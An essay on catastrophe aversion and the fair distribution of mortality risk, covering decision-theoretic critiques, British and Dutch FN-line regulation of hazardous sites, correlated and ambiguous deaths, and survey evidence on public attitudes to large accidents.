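In *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion* (2002), the philosopher Martin Peterson defines a catastrophe as any outcome whose utility falls below some threshold. Stefánsson reports Peterson's proof that aversion to catastrophe in this sense violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory. Such thresholds are therefore a problem for anyone who accepts the weaker principles, even if they don't accept the whole theory.

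Defining a catastrophe by a threshold number of deaths can lead to bad choices. Suppose a planner calls 100 deaths a catastrophe and minimises the probability of catastrophe before she considers anything else. She would accept 99 certain deaths to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 deaths. If the possible accident would kill 99 people instead of 100, she would reverse her choice.

Expected utility theory excludes such a rule because it requires that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a modest benefit. Stefánsson's example is a project that would increase global GDP by 0.1% but carries some risk of human extinction. According to the theory, the project is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is low enough. Some people find this unacceptable, though they may accept a small risk of their own death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

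Peterson's result does not affect a planner whose utility function is $-d^2$, where $d$ is the number of deaths. She has no threshold. She satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory and dislikes every mean-preserving spread of deaths.

Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, complain that expected utility theory permits too little spending on unlikely disasters. If the present situation has a utility of 1 and the catastrophe has 0, removing a chance $p$ of catastrophe is worth at most $p$. They conclude that planners with different attitudes to risk will tend to make similar decisions, and will fail to prevent some disasters that they could have avoided cheaply. But a small amount of utility can represent many lives. In Sunstein's first problem, the planner who uses $-d^2$ may give up at most a millionth of the utility scale, and that millionth is worth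 the 200,000 certain deaths calculated earlier.

### Catastrophe avoidance and future generations

Economists often give less weight to the welfare of later generations, and critics regard this as unfair to them. Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber ask in the title of a 2008 paper whether preferences for catastrophe avoidance can reconcile such discounting with fairness between generations. Rheinberger and Treich describe their welfare function, which takes the expected value of

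$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[1-\prod_i(1-\varepsilon u_i)\right],$$

where $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ and the product runs over everybody. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the planner's attitude to catastrophe. If two people have a welfare of 1 when alive and 0 when dead, a coin toss over which of them dies scores 1. An even chance that both die scores $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the planner is averse to catastrophe when $\varepsilon$ is positive. People whose welfare is certain multiply the product by the same amount under every policy, which means that bystanders can't change her ranking as they could with Fleurbaey's criterion.

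The formula also applies to discounting if $i$ stands for generations instead of people. It treats all generations alike, and if all of them are certain to live equally good lives, the planner gives each the same weight. But suppose each generation has a 0.1% chance of being the last. A utilitarian then gives each generation 0.999 times the weight of the one before, because it is slightly less likely to exist. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a welfare of 1 for every generation that lives, the catastrophe-averse planner gives each generation 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989, times the weight of the one before. After a hundred generations, the utilitarian's weight has fallen to 0.90 and the catastrophe-averse planner's to 0.33.

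She has no bias against people born later. But a benefit to a distant generation helps only if history is long, in which case many generations have already lived well. A benefit to an early generation also helps if history is short, which is the outcome she most wants to improve.

The same formula gives surprisingly little extra support for preventing extinction now. In this example, a utilitarian values removing a 0.1% chance of extinction after the present generation as much as that generation's entire welfare. The catastrophe-averse planner values it at 99% of that generation's welfare. She puts more weight on avoiding a short history, but for the same reason she also puts more weight on the welfare of people alive today.

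### How regulators set limits

Lichtenstein and her colleagues concluded in 1990 that society can achieve only one of three goals: minimizing deaths, equalizing risks, or avoiding catastrophe. Regulators of dangerous sites try to give some weight to all three. They cap the risk to any individual, limit the frequency of large accidents, and then ask whether further reductions in risk are worth the cost.

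In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classed an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE also proposed that the risk from a single industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith observe that the document clearly defines the boundaries for individual risk but gives only guidance on risk to groups.

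The Netherlands capped the annual risk of death from a dangerous site at 1 in a million for any nearby home. Its guide values for "group risk" were 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000.

Engineers draw such limits on a chart with the number of deaths $N$ along the bottom and the frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, so a limit of the form $F = L/N^\alpha$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The Dutch values lie on a line with slope −2, because accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. HSE gave only one point, but analysts often draw a line with slope −1 through it, so that accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer.

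| Accidents that kill at least | British point extended at slope −1 | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 50 people | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The engineer Niels Peter Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that $F \times N$ is constant along a line with slope −1. So if each site can have only one size of accident, all sites on the line have the same expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich interpret a steeper line as catastrophe aversion. On the Dutch line, a site where an accident could kill 1,000 people is allowed only a hundredth of the expected deaths allowed at a site where one could kill 10.

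A site can meet the cap on individual risk but exceed the line for group risk, or the reverse. Suppose an explosion could kill 1,000 residents with an annual probability of 1 in 10 million. Each resident's risk is only a tenth of the Dutch cap, but the frequency is 100 times the line's guide value. If a site instead exposes one isolated resident to an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, it exceeds the cap but not the line. Because the cap applies directly to probabilities, the regulator does not need a convex curve over deaths to express concern for individuals. But once everybody is below the cap, it does not make their risks more equal.

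British operators who meet the limits must still reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the effort put into demonstrating this should be proportionate to the level of risk. Operators can reject a safety measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* repeats the principle that this judgment should take account of large numbers of people being killed at once. Catastrophe aversion can therefore affect British decisions even where the line has a slope of −1.

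The Dutch rules changed in January 2024, when the Environment Act took effect. Under the earlier system, the individual limit was strict, but an authority could exceed the guide value for groups if it gave reasons, according to the Dutch website Omgevingsweb. The Act keeps the individual limit but replaces the group-risk test with designated "attention areas" around sites where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people, as the Dutch Institute for Public Safety (NIPV) describes in *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet* explains that the test was replaced because an evaluation found that the charts did not fit well with how officials and citizens think about risk. The new rules also create a category for buildings whose users can't get themselves to safety, such as hospitals and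 primary schools.

The old values are still used in some cases. In its 2024 guide, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18*, the province of South Holland still requires a calculation when a new development in an attention area might raise the group risk above the guide value.

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that criterion FN‐lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. A site fails only if $F$, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill $N$ or more people, exceeds the limit at some value of $N$. Suppose the limit is $F = 1/N$. A site whose only accidents kill exactly 100 people and happen 0.0101 times a year fails, with 1.01 expected deaths a year. A site where $F$ is 1% below the limit at every $N$ up to 100, and no accident kills more than 100, passes with about 5.1 expected deaths a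 year.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two sites. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the same limit. One site has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. Each site is exactly at the limit. The combined system has two allowances, so its limit is $2/N$, and it should be at this limit too. But accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times a year against an allowance of 0.2, and those that kill at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year against an allowance of 0.02. The system therefore uses at most 55% of its allowance. If both sites had 80% more accidents, the combined system would still pass, although each site would fail on its own.

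Evans and Verlander recommend that regulators minimise the expected harm from accidents instead. Expected harms from different sites add up, so two sites that are each at their limit are also at their combined limit. The regulator still has to decide how the harm from one accident grows with the number of deaths. If she makes it proportional, she counts only expected deaths, and if she makes it grow faster, she has to justify the exponent she chooses.

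## When deaths are correlated or their dependence is unknown

The theorem in *Equity and Public Risk* compares only independent risks, but a flood, an explosion or a fault in a widely used product can kill many people together. Bernard and colleagues work out how correlation between deaths affects the conflict between equal risks and catastrophe avoidance. Blanchet and colleagues assume that the planner knows nothing about how the deaths depend on each other.

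### Two people with correlated risks

As the proof of Keeney's theorem for two people showed, a transfer of risk matters to the planner only through $\pi_2$, the probability that both die. If the two people's risks are $p$ and $q$, and the correlation between their deaths is $r$, then

$$\pi_2 = pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

The first term is the probability for independent deaths, and equalising the risks always raises it. But the policy that equalises the risks may also change $r$ in the second term, which can make $\pi_2$ fall.

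Suppose Ann and Bob have independent risks of death of 0.6 and 0.4, so that both die with probability 0.24. If a fair draw instead picks exactly one of them to die, each has a risk of 0.5 and they never die together. Expected deaths are one in both cases, but under the draw the number of deaths no longer varies. A planner with utility $-d^2$, where $d$ is the number of deaths, has an expected utility of −1 under the draw and −1.48 under the independent risks. In this example, she can equalize the risks and also avoid the chance of both dying.

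Bernard and colleagues first hold both individual risks fixed and vary only the dependence. For two people, a higher correlation, a higher probability $\pi_2$ that both die, a higher variance and a more catastrophic distribution are then equivalent. They next hold only expected deaths fixed, so risk can be transferred from one person to the other. The distribution still becomes more catastrophic exactly when $\pi_2$ rises. In their main example, one person has a risk of 1/2, the other has an independent risk of 1/4, and a transfer gives each a risk of 3/8.

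| | Correlation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| After, perfectly correlated | 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |
| After, independent | 0 | 0.391 | 0.469 | 0.141 |
| After, slightly negative | −0.067 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| After, never both | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last four rows are equally fair to the two people. The transfer does not change the distribution of total deaths when the correlation is −0.067, and makes it less catastrophic when the correlation is lower.

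For a transfer of $\delta$ from the person with risk $p$ to the person with the lower risk $q$, the general threshold is

$$r^* = \frac{r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)} - \delta(p-q-\delta)}{\sqrt{p'(1-p')\,q'(1-q')}},$$

where $p' = p-\delta$ and $q' = q+\delta$ are the new risks. The total becomes more catastrophic if the new correlation is above $r^*$ and less catastrophic if it is below. For Ann and Bob, the threshold is −0.04. They don't need a draw that rules out a double death. A mechanism that gives their deaths a correlation of −0.05 would do, since both would then die with probability 0.2375 instead of the original 0.24.

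For the small risks regulators usually deal with, the threshold is very close to the old correlation. Suppose two people have independent risks of 0.015 and 0.005, and a policy changes both to 0.01. If the deaths stay independent, the chance that both die rises from 75 to 100 in a million. If the policy also creates a correlation of 0.1, that chance rises to 1,090 in a million, and almost all the increase comes from the correlation.

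Keeney's conflict still arises in several cases even if we don't assume that deaths are independent. If the correlation between the two deaths stays the same or rises, a transfer makes the total at least as catastrophic as before. The same is true if the two deaths already coincided as rarely as their risks allowed, because no policy with the same expected deaths can then be less catastrophic. This includes cases where one person was certain to die or perfectly safe before the transfer.

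Keeping the dependence the same can describe very different policies. If two people have risks of 0.8 and 0.3, the correlation between their deaths must lie between −0.76 and 0.33. At the upper limit, the safer person dies only if the other does. After a transfer that gives each a risk of 0.55, that same rule produces a correlation of 1. A planner who kept the correlation at 0.33 would therefore weaken the link between the deaths and raise $\pi_2$ from 0.3 to about 0.38. A planner who kept the rule would triple the correlation and raise $\pi_2$ to 0.55.

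Negative correlations require some mechanism that keeps people from dying together. A more ordinary way to equalize risks without making joint deaths more likely is to reduce an existing positive correlation. Suppose one event threatens two workers, whose risks are 0.3 and 0.1, and the safer worker dies only if the other does. Both then die with probability 0.1. If the planner moves them to separate buildings where each has an independent risk of 0.2, that probability falls to 0.04. The risks don't have to be fully independent. With both at 0.2, the probability that both die is lower than before as long as the correlation is below 0.375, compared with about 0.51 originally.

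The opposite can also happen. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system that evens out differences in driving skill. People's accident risks become more equal, but a software bug could make every car that uses the system crash on the same day.

### More than two people

Bernard and colleagues identify the most and least catastrophic distributions of the number of deaths for any set of individual risks. In the most catastrophic, deaths are nested, so each person dies only if everybody at higher risk dies too. In the least catastrophic, the number of deaths is always the average rounded up or down to a whole number. If three people have risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, the least catastrophic distribution has one death with probability 3/4 and two deaths with probability 1/4. Its variance is 3/16, compared with 11/16 if the deaths are uncorrelated and 27/16 if they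 are nested.

Between these extremes, a single number is no longer enough to compare two hazards. Suppose one hazard kills one of three people with probability 3/5 and all three with probability 2/5. Another kills nobody with probability 1/5, two people with probability 3/5 and all three with probability 1/5. Both have 1.8 expected deaths. The first is twice as likely to kill all three people, but the second is twice as likely to kill at least two, so neither is more catastrophic than the other.

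Correlations between pairs of deaths also don't determine whether a catastrophe-averse planner would oppose equalising risks. Bernard and colleagues construct a case in which three people have risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a transfer brings all three risks to 1/2. Every pair of deaths is uncorrelated before and after the transfer. The variance of the total rises from 5/8 to 6/8, and they show that it must rise whenever all pairs stay uncorrelated. But the probability that all three people die falls from 1/8 to zero, so some catastrophe-averse planners would welcome the transfer.

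They extend their two-person threshold to larger groups by assuming that the transfer does not affect the dependence among the others. Their formal condition is narrower, and allows the transfer to change what happens to the pair only when everyone else survives. Keeney's case doesn't satisfy this condition, because moving an independent risk from Ann to Bob also changes how often each of them dies alongside Carol.

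A slightly more general rule covers both cases. Suppose that, given any number of deaths among the others, the transfer leaves the pair's expected deaths unchanged and does not lower the probability that both die. The two-person calculation then applies for each number, so the total can't become less catastrophic.

If the policy may also change how the other people's deaths depend on each other, we cannot conclude anything from the transfer alone. A transfer between two people can change the variance of their total by at most 1. If 1,000 other people each have a risk of 0.01, the variance of their total can be anything from 0 to 9,900, so a small change in their dependence can outweigh any change in the pair's variance.

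Even when the dependence among other people's deaths stays fixed, the variance of the total number of deaths can change if risk moves between two people, because one may be more likely than the other to die along with many others. Suppose that a flood with probability 0.03 would kill Ann and her 98 neighbours in a valley, while Bob lives on a hill and has an independent risk of 0.01 at work. The planner can move rescue equipment from Bob's workplace to the valley, which would save Ann in one flood out of three and double Bob's risk. Each of them then has a risk of 0.02. Ann's and Bob's deaths are independent of each other before and after the move, but the variance falls by about 1.9 because Ann is now less likely to die along with her neighbours. Bernard and colleagues account for this effect in a version of their variance threshold that adds a term for how the pair's deaths vary with everybody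 else's.

### When the dependence is unknown

All these results require the planner to know how the deaths depend on one another, and often she doesn't. Blanchet and colleagues imagine an official who must protect three buildings from an earthquake and has enough resources to make two of them completely safe. If she does, exactly one building collapses. If she spreads the resources evenly, each building collapses with probability 1/3, but how many collapse together depends on the epicentre, the soil and the alignment of the buildings. It might be that exactly one always collapses, or that all three collapse with probability 1/3 and none do otherwise.

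The individual risks determine which distributions of total deaths are possible across all patterns of dependence. With two people and one expected death, the least equal risks are 1 and 0. Exactly one person then dies, so only one distribution is possible. If each person's risk is 1/2, the probability $s$ that both die can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The probability that nobody dies is also $s$, and the probability that exactly one person dies is $1-2s$. Equal risks therefore allow the same distribution as the unequal risks, when $s = 0$, and infinitely many others.

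Blanchet and colleagues prove that this holds in general and in both directions. One distribution of risk is more equal than another exactly when it allows every distribution of total deaths that the other allows. (Two distributions that differ only in who bears which risk allow the same totals.)

To see why making risks more equal never rules out a possible death toll, suppose Ann's risk $p$ is higher than Bob's risk $q$, with any pattern of dependence. A lottery then swaps their fates with probability $t$, so that Ann suffers whatever would have happened to Bob and vice versa. The swap never changes how many people die, but Ann's risk becomes $(1-t)p + tq$ and Bob's becomes $(1-t)q + tp$, which moves $t(p-q)$ of risk from Ann to Bob. Values of $t$ between 0 and 1/2 give every transfer that makes their risks more equal. A series of such transfers can reach any more equal distribution of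 risk, and every death toll that was possible before is still possible afterwards.

The proof of the other direction uses nested deaths. The expected number of deaths beyond the first is then the sum of all the individual risks except the highest, the expected number beyond the second is the sum of all except the two highest, and so on. No other pattern of dependence makes these numbers larger. So if one set of risks allows every total that a second set allows, each of its sums must be at least as large as the second's. Both sets have the same expected deaths, so the first set's highest risk can't be higher than the second's, its two highest can't add up to more, and so on down the list. These are the conditions for the first set to be more equal.

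Neither of the earlier sets of risks, (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), is more equal than the other. When deaths are nested, the expected number of deaths beyond the first death is 2/5 for the first set and 1/2 for the second. The expected number beyond the second death is 1/5 for the first set and 0 for the second. Each set therefore allows a distribution of total deaths that the other rules out, even though the first set gives a more spread-out total when deaths are independent.

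### Planning for the worst case

Economists call uncertainty about which probability distribution is right "ambiguity". Voorhoeve (2017), in *Egalitarianism under Ambiguity*, gives new medical treatments and climate policies as common examples, and thinks there are good reasons to let decision-makers be cautious about ambiguity. The best-known cautious rule, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, ranks each policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions the planner considers possible.

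Blanchet and colleagues apply this rule to three people whose risks of death are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and who could instead have risks of 0.5 each. The planner's utility is $-d^2$. The table adds the values for independent deaths.

| Dependence | Risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Risks of 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (nested deaths) | −2.9 | −4.5 |
| Independent deaths | −2.68 | −3.00 |
| Best case (always one or two deaths) | −2.5 | −2.5 |

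In the worst case for the unequal risks, all three people die with probability 0.1, exactly two with probability 0.4 and exactly one with probability 0.4. In the worst case for the equal risks, all three die with probability 0.5. Equalizing the risks can't improve the best case, because the least spread-out distribution of total deaths depends only on expected deaths, which are 1.5 either way. It therefore adds only possibilities that this planner likes less than the best one she already had. Even when deaths are independent, the equal risks score lower than the unequal risks do in their worst case.

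A less cautious planner might give some weight to the best case as well. If she weights the two cases equally, the move to equal risks lowers her score from −2.7 to −3.5. Blanchet and colleagues describe such planners by the weight $\alpha$ that they put on the worst case, with $1-\alpha$ on the best, and they prove three results about comparisons with fixed expected deaths:

- The planner never objects to more equal risks exactly when her utility is convex or she looks only at the best case.
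- She never objects to a smaller set of possible distributions exactly when her utility is concave or she looks only at the worst case.
- She satisfies both conditions only if she is indifferent to how the risk is distributed.

With concave utility, equality doesn't change the best case and can only worsen the worst case. With convex utility, the nested deaths become the best case and the least spread-out total becomes the worst, so equality can only help. For anyone who gives both cases some weight, the first result therefore preserves a weak form of Keeney's condition, convex utility, without assuming independence. A catastrophe-averse planner with concave utility who considers only the best case is indifferent to equalizing risks.

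As with independent risks, she can avoid this by scoring equality separately, though it is now harder. Blanchet and colleagues let her maximise worst-case utility minus a penalty for unequal risks. Suppose there are 1.5 expected deaths among three people, and the penalty is 10 times the sum of squared differences from the average risk. She then chooses risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With a weight of 100 she chooses 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51. No finite weight makes the risks exactly equal, because as they get closer, each further step reduces the squared differences by less but worsens the worst case by the same amount. If the penalty is instead proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest risks, any weight above 2 leads her to equalise them completely.

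Caution works against equality here because the planner applies the worst-case rule to the total number of deaths, but it can also favor equality. Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler, in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, had already used a similar rule to combine equality of chances and equality of outcomes. Their planner calculates several weighted averages and judges by the lowest. Suppose she averages two people's chances of survival twice, once giving Ann double Bob's weight and once the reverse. Chances of 0.8 and 1 have a lowest average of 0.867, while chances of 0.9 each average 0.9 both times, so she prefers equal chances. For uncertain incomes, *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* shows that, under a few assumptions, a planner's evaluation must lie strictly between one based purely on chances and one based purely on outcomes.

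The two aims can even support the same choice when the planner is uncertain about individual risks. If Ann's risk is 0.1 and Bob's is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, a cautious planner has two reasons to protect Bob. He may be much worse off than Ann, and protecting him limits the harm from the planner's ignorance. Voorhoeve (2021), in *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, defends such a view for new pandemics and climate change, and concludes that it gives policymakers especially strong reasons to guard against both individual and collective misfortune.

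The philosopher Thomas Rowe and Voorhoeve set out such a theory in 2018. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian, 2020) argues that it recommends the wrong action in a two-stage version of Daniel Ellsberg's choice between bets with known and unknown odds. The objection is to ambiguity aversion in moral decisions, so a planner who accepts it also has less reason to worry about the larger set of possibilities that comes with equal risks.

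### How likely is the worst case?

Equalizing risks can enlarge the set of possible distributions without adding worse ones. Blanchet and colleagues show that their result holds for any measure of collective loss that treats people alike, and one such measure counts only whether anybody dies. If three people face risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of at least one death is between 0.9 and 1. If each faces a risk of 0.5, it is between 0.5 and 1, so equality adds only better possibilities. If the planner instead counts only whether everybody dies, as she might when protecting the last members of an endangered species, equality raises the highest possible probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and adds only worse possibilities.

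A larger set doesn't make a catastrophe more probable either. Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and the planner knows nothing about the dependence. In the worst case, a single event kills them all, which has an expected utility of −10 million if her utility is $-d^2$. Under the worst-case rule, she would prefer the certain deaths of 3,162 named people to these ten expected deaths, even if she has no reason to think that a common cause exists. Few people would follow the rule that far. It is most defensible when the planner has a specific reason to fear that the deaths will coincide.

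Other ways of handling ambiguity take account of how plausible each distribution is. In one, the "smooth" model, the planner assigns a probability to each possible distribution and may then give extra weight to the bad ones. Blanchet and colleagues note that the larger set alone does not determine her choice here, because she must also assign these probabilities for each policy, and there is no standard way to do so. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the three people's deaths are nested and a 99% chance that they are independent, and she gives no extra weight to the bad case. She then judges equal risks to be worse than unequal risks by 0.33, compared with 1.6 under the worst-case rule and 0.32 if she is certain that the deaths are independent.

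She can also learn about the dependence. With utility $-d^2$, she only needs to learn how likely each pair is to die together, because those probabilities and the individual risks determine the expected value of $d^2$.

| What the planner knows about every pair | Worst case, unequal risks | Worst case, equal risks | Cost of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.90 | −4.50 | 1.60 |
| The correlation is at most 0.1 | −2.76 | −3.15 | 0.39 |
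| The correlation is zero | −2.68 | −3.00 | 0.32 |

A rough upper limit on the correlation between deaths removes most of the added catastrophe risk from equalizing individual risks. The remainder is close to the increase in Keeney's independent case, which no information about dependence would remove. Information can also break the equivalence between a policy being more equal and its having a larger set of possible distributions of deaths. If the planner knows that the deaths are independent, each policy has only one possible distribution, and neither policy's set contains the other's. Blanchet and colleagues leave open which kinds of partial knowledge preserve the equivalence.

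Finally, the planner may be able to change the dependence between deaths without changing anyone's individual risk. Suppose a million people drink from one reservoir, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that contamination kills them all. If 100 reservoirs serve 10,000 people each, with the same but independent chances of contamination, everyone's risk is still 1 in 100,000 and expected deaths are still ten. The variance of the total falls by a factor of 100. The chance that somebody dies rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, so a planner with convex utility would keep the single reservoir. A catastrophe-averse planner would pay to build the others, which would leave individual risks equal.

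## What people choose when asked

Many government agencies give extra weight to accidents that could kill many people, because they believe the public is especially averse to them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even if the small ones did more harm in total. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, objects that nobody had shown lay people want officials to decide this way.

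Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people to take the planner's place and choose between policies. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from 16 works, and they count 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing catastrophe aversion and three as mixed. The surveys asked quite different questions, however, and some hardly involve the spread of deaths.

### A certain death or independent risks

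Hammerton and colleagues asked people to choose between prospect A, the certain death of one unidentified person, and prospect B, independent risks for everyone. The question was part of a pilot for a British government study of road safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that the pilot took place in Newcastle in 1980 with 120 respondents, who seemed comfortable with probabilities. Rheinberger and Treich report answers to this question from 118 respondents, 100 of whom accepted the certain death.

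Individual risks and expected deaths are the same under both prospects, so neither fairness of chances nor expected loss can explain the answers. The question therefore isolates attitudes to spread in the number of deaths, but it tests only a small difference, because the variance rises only from 0 to 0.99.

But when Keller and Sarin asked 53 people, 42 chose the independent risks. Support for the certain death was 85% in one group and about 21% in the other, a gap far too large to be chance. The two groups may have pictured the certain death differently. Rheinberger and Treich describe prospect A as sacrificing one person so that the other 99 survive. Anyone who imagines a planner killing somebody has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to spread, and this reason disappears if the death is an accident whose victim nobody knows yet.

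Keller and Sarin also posed a case in which 100 islanders each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease. There are 3,000 milligrams of serum. If everyone gets 30 milligrams, each person's risk falls to 10%. If the 50 people in the north get 60 milligrams each, their risk falls to 5%, and the risk for the 50 in the south stays at 15%. The risks are independent, and ten deaths are expected either way. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

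| Question | Individual risks | Variance of the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain death or independent risks (Hammerton and colleagues) | 0.01 for everyone in both | 0 or 0.99 | 100 of 118 chose the certain death |
| The same question (Keller and Sarin) | 0.01 for everyone in both | 0 or 0.99 | 42 of 53 chose the independent risks |
| Equal or unequal doses of serum (Keller and Sarin) | 0.10 for everyone, or 0.05 and 0.15 | 9 or 8.75 | 52 of 53 chose equal doses |

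Rheinberger and Treich count the serum result as catastrophe acceptance, since equal doses give the more spread-out total. They are technically correct, but equal doses barely increase the spread. For a planner with utility $-d^2$, the extra variance of 0.25 is about as bad as 0.012 additional expected deaths. Even such a planner would choose equal doses if she cared slightly about fairness. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and people almost always named the one they had chosen. So the serum question is good evidence that people accept Keeney's equity condition, but hardly any evidence that they accept the preference for spread-out totals that he derived from it.

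### Deaths or lives saved

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the best-known question of this kind in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Under one programme, 400 people will die. Under the other, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. Given this choice, 78% of respondents chose the gamble. Other respondents read about the same two programmes in terms of lives saved. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain result.

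Expected deaths are 400 in every case, and the gamble has a standard deviation of about 283 deaths. This is far more spread than in Hammerton's question, yet whether a majority appears to welcome or avoid catastrophe depends on the wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and Rheinberger and Treich note that dozens of replications have confirmed it. In 2001 James Druckman tried a version that gave both the deaths and the lives saved for each outcome. A small majority still took the gamble, and 43% chose the certain result, compared with 23% when the question mentioned only deaths and 68% when it mentioned only lives saved.

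In his 1983 study, Baruch Fischhoff described the choices only in terms of deaths, which he considered the natural way to present such decisions. He varied the probabilities and the number of deaths, from 100 to 100,000, and at least 70% of respondents took the gamble in every version. This is among the strongest results in the list because it holds across very different death tolls. But we don't know how many respondents would have switched if he had described the same programmes in terms of lives saved.

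Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara changed people's answers to the disease problem in another way, by first showing them death tolls from various events. People's choices depended on the distribution of those tolls. Olivola and Sagara suggest that people judge a number of deaths by comparing it with others they remember. Someone who remembers many accidents with a few deaths and hardly any with hundreds will rank both 400 and 600 near the top, so the additional 200 deaths will make little difference to their judgment. If they are right, people may have no fixed curve, relating the number of deaths to how bad it seems, for a survey to measure.

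### One large accident or many small ones

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how much it should spend on safety. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports the results. In early 1994, 222 people in discussion groups considered the statement that 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25–30 deaths in separate accidents. 20% agreed and 67% disagreed.

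Rheinberger and Treich take this to mean that 67% considered separate accidents worse. But a person who thinks the two are equally bad would also disagree with the statement. A second question asked people to choose between two safety schemes that cost the same, one expected to prevent 25–30 deaths in large accidents over 25 years and the other expected to prevent as many in small accidents. Of the respondents, 23% chose the scheme for large accidents, 46% chose the one for small accidents, and 31% considered them equally good. Most people therefore saw no reason to prioritize large accidents, but fewer than half wanted to prioritize small ones.

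The researchers then asked everyone with a preference how many accidents the small-accident scheme would have to prevent for the two schemes to be equally good. By a simple average of their answers, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later abandoned this average because, as Jones-Lee and Spackman explain, it can make each kind of accident appear to be worth more than the other. If half the respondents value preventing a death in a large accident twice as highly as preventing one in a small accident, and the other half do the reverse, the ratios are 2 and 1/2, which average 1.25 whether we divide large by small or small by large. The researchers instead gave each respondent's preferred scheme a score of 1 and the other scheme a fraction, then compared the average scores. This lowered the figure from 0.98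 to 0.79.

The discussions also revealed that some participants doubted that spending money to prevent large accidents would work, because each has a unique and unpredictable cause. The question had stated that both schemes would prevent the same number of deaths, but these people apparently did not believe it. They could have thought a disaster much worse than separate accidents and still have chosen the scheme for small ones.

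Other surveys also found more support for preventing small accidents. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues surveyed Swedes about traffic safety in 2012. Members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one victim, while public administrators were split, with about 40% on each side and 20% indifferent.

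British rail surveys came closer to neutrality. From 1994 British Rail had valued preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times the figure for roads, when an accident threatened many people who had little control over it. But in a 1998 study of 130 people, only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received enormous press coverage. When researchers repeated the study with 150 people from the London commuter area, the figure was still only 23%. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002), who report both studies, conclude that feelings about different hazards affect people's priorities, but much less than the differences in official values suggest.

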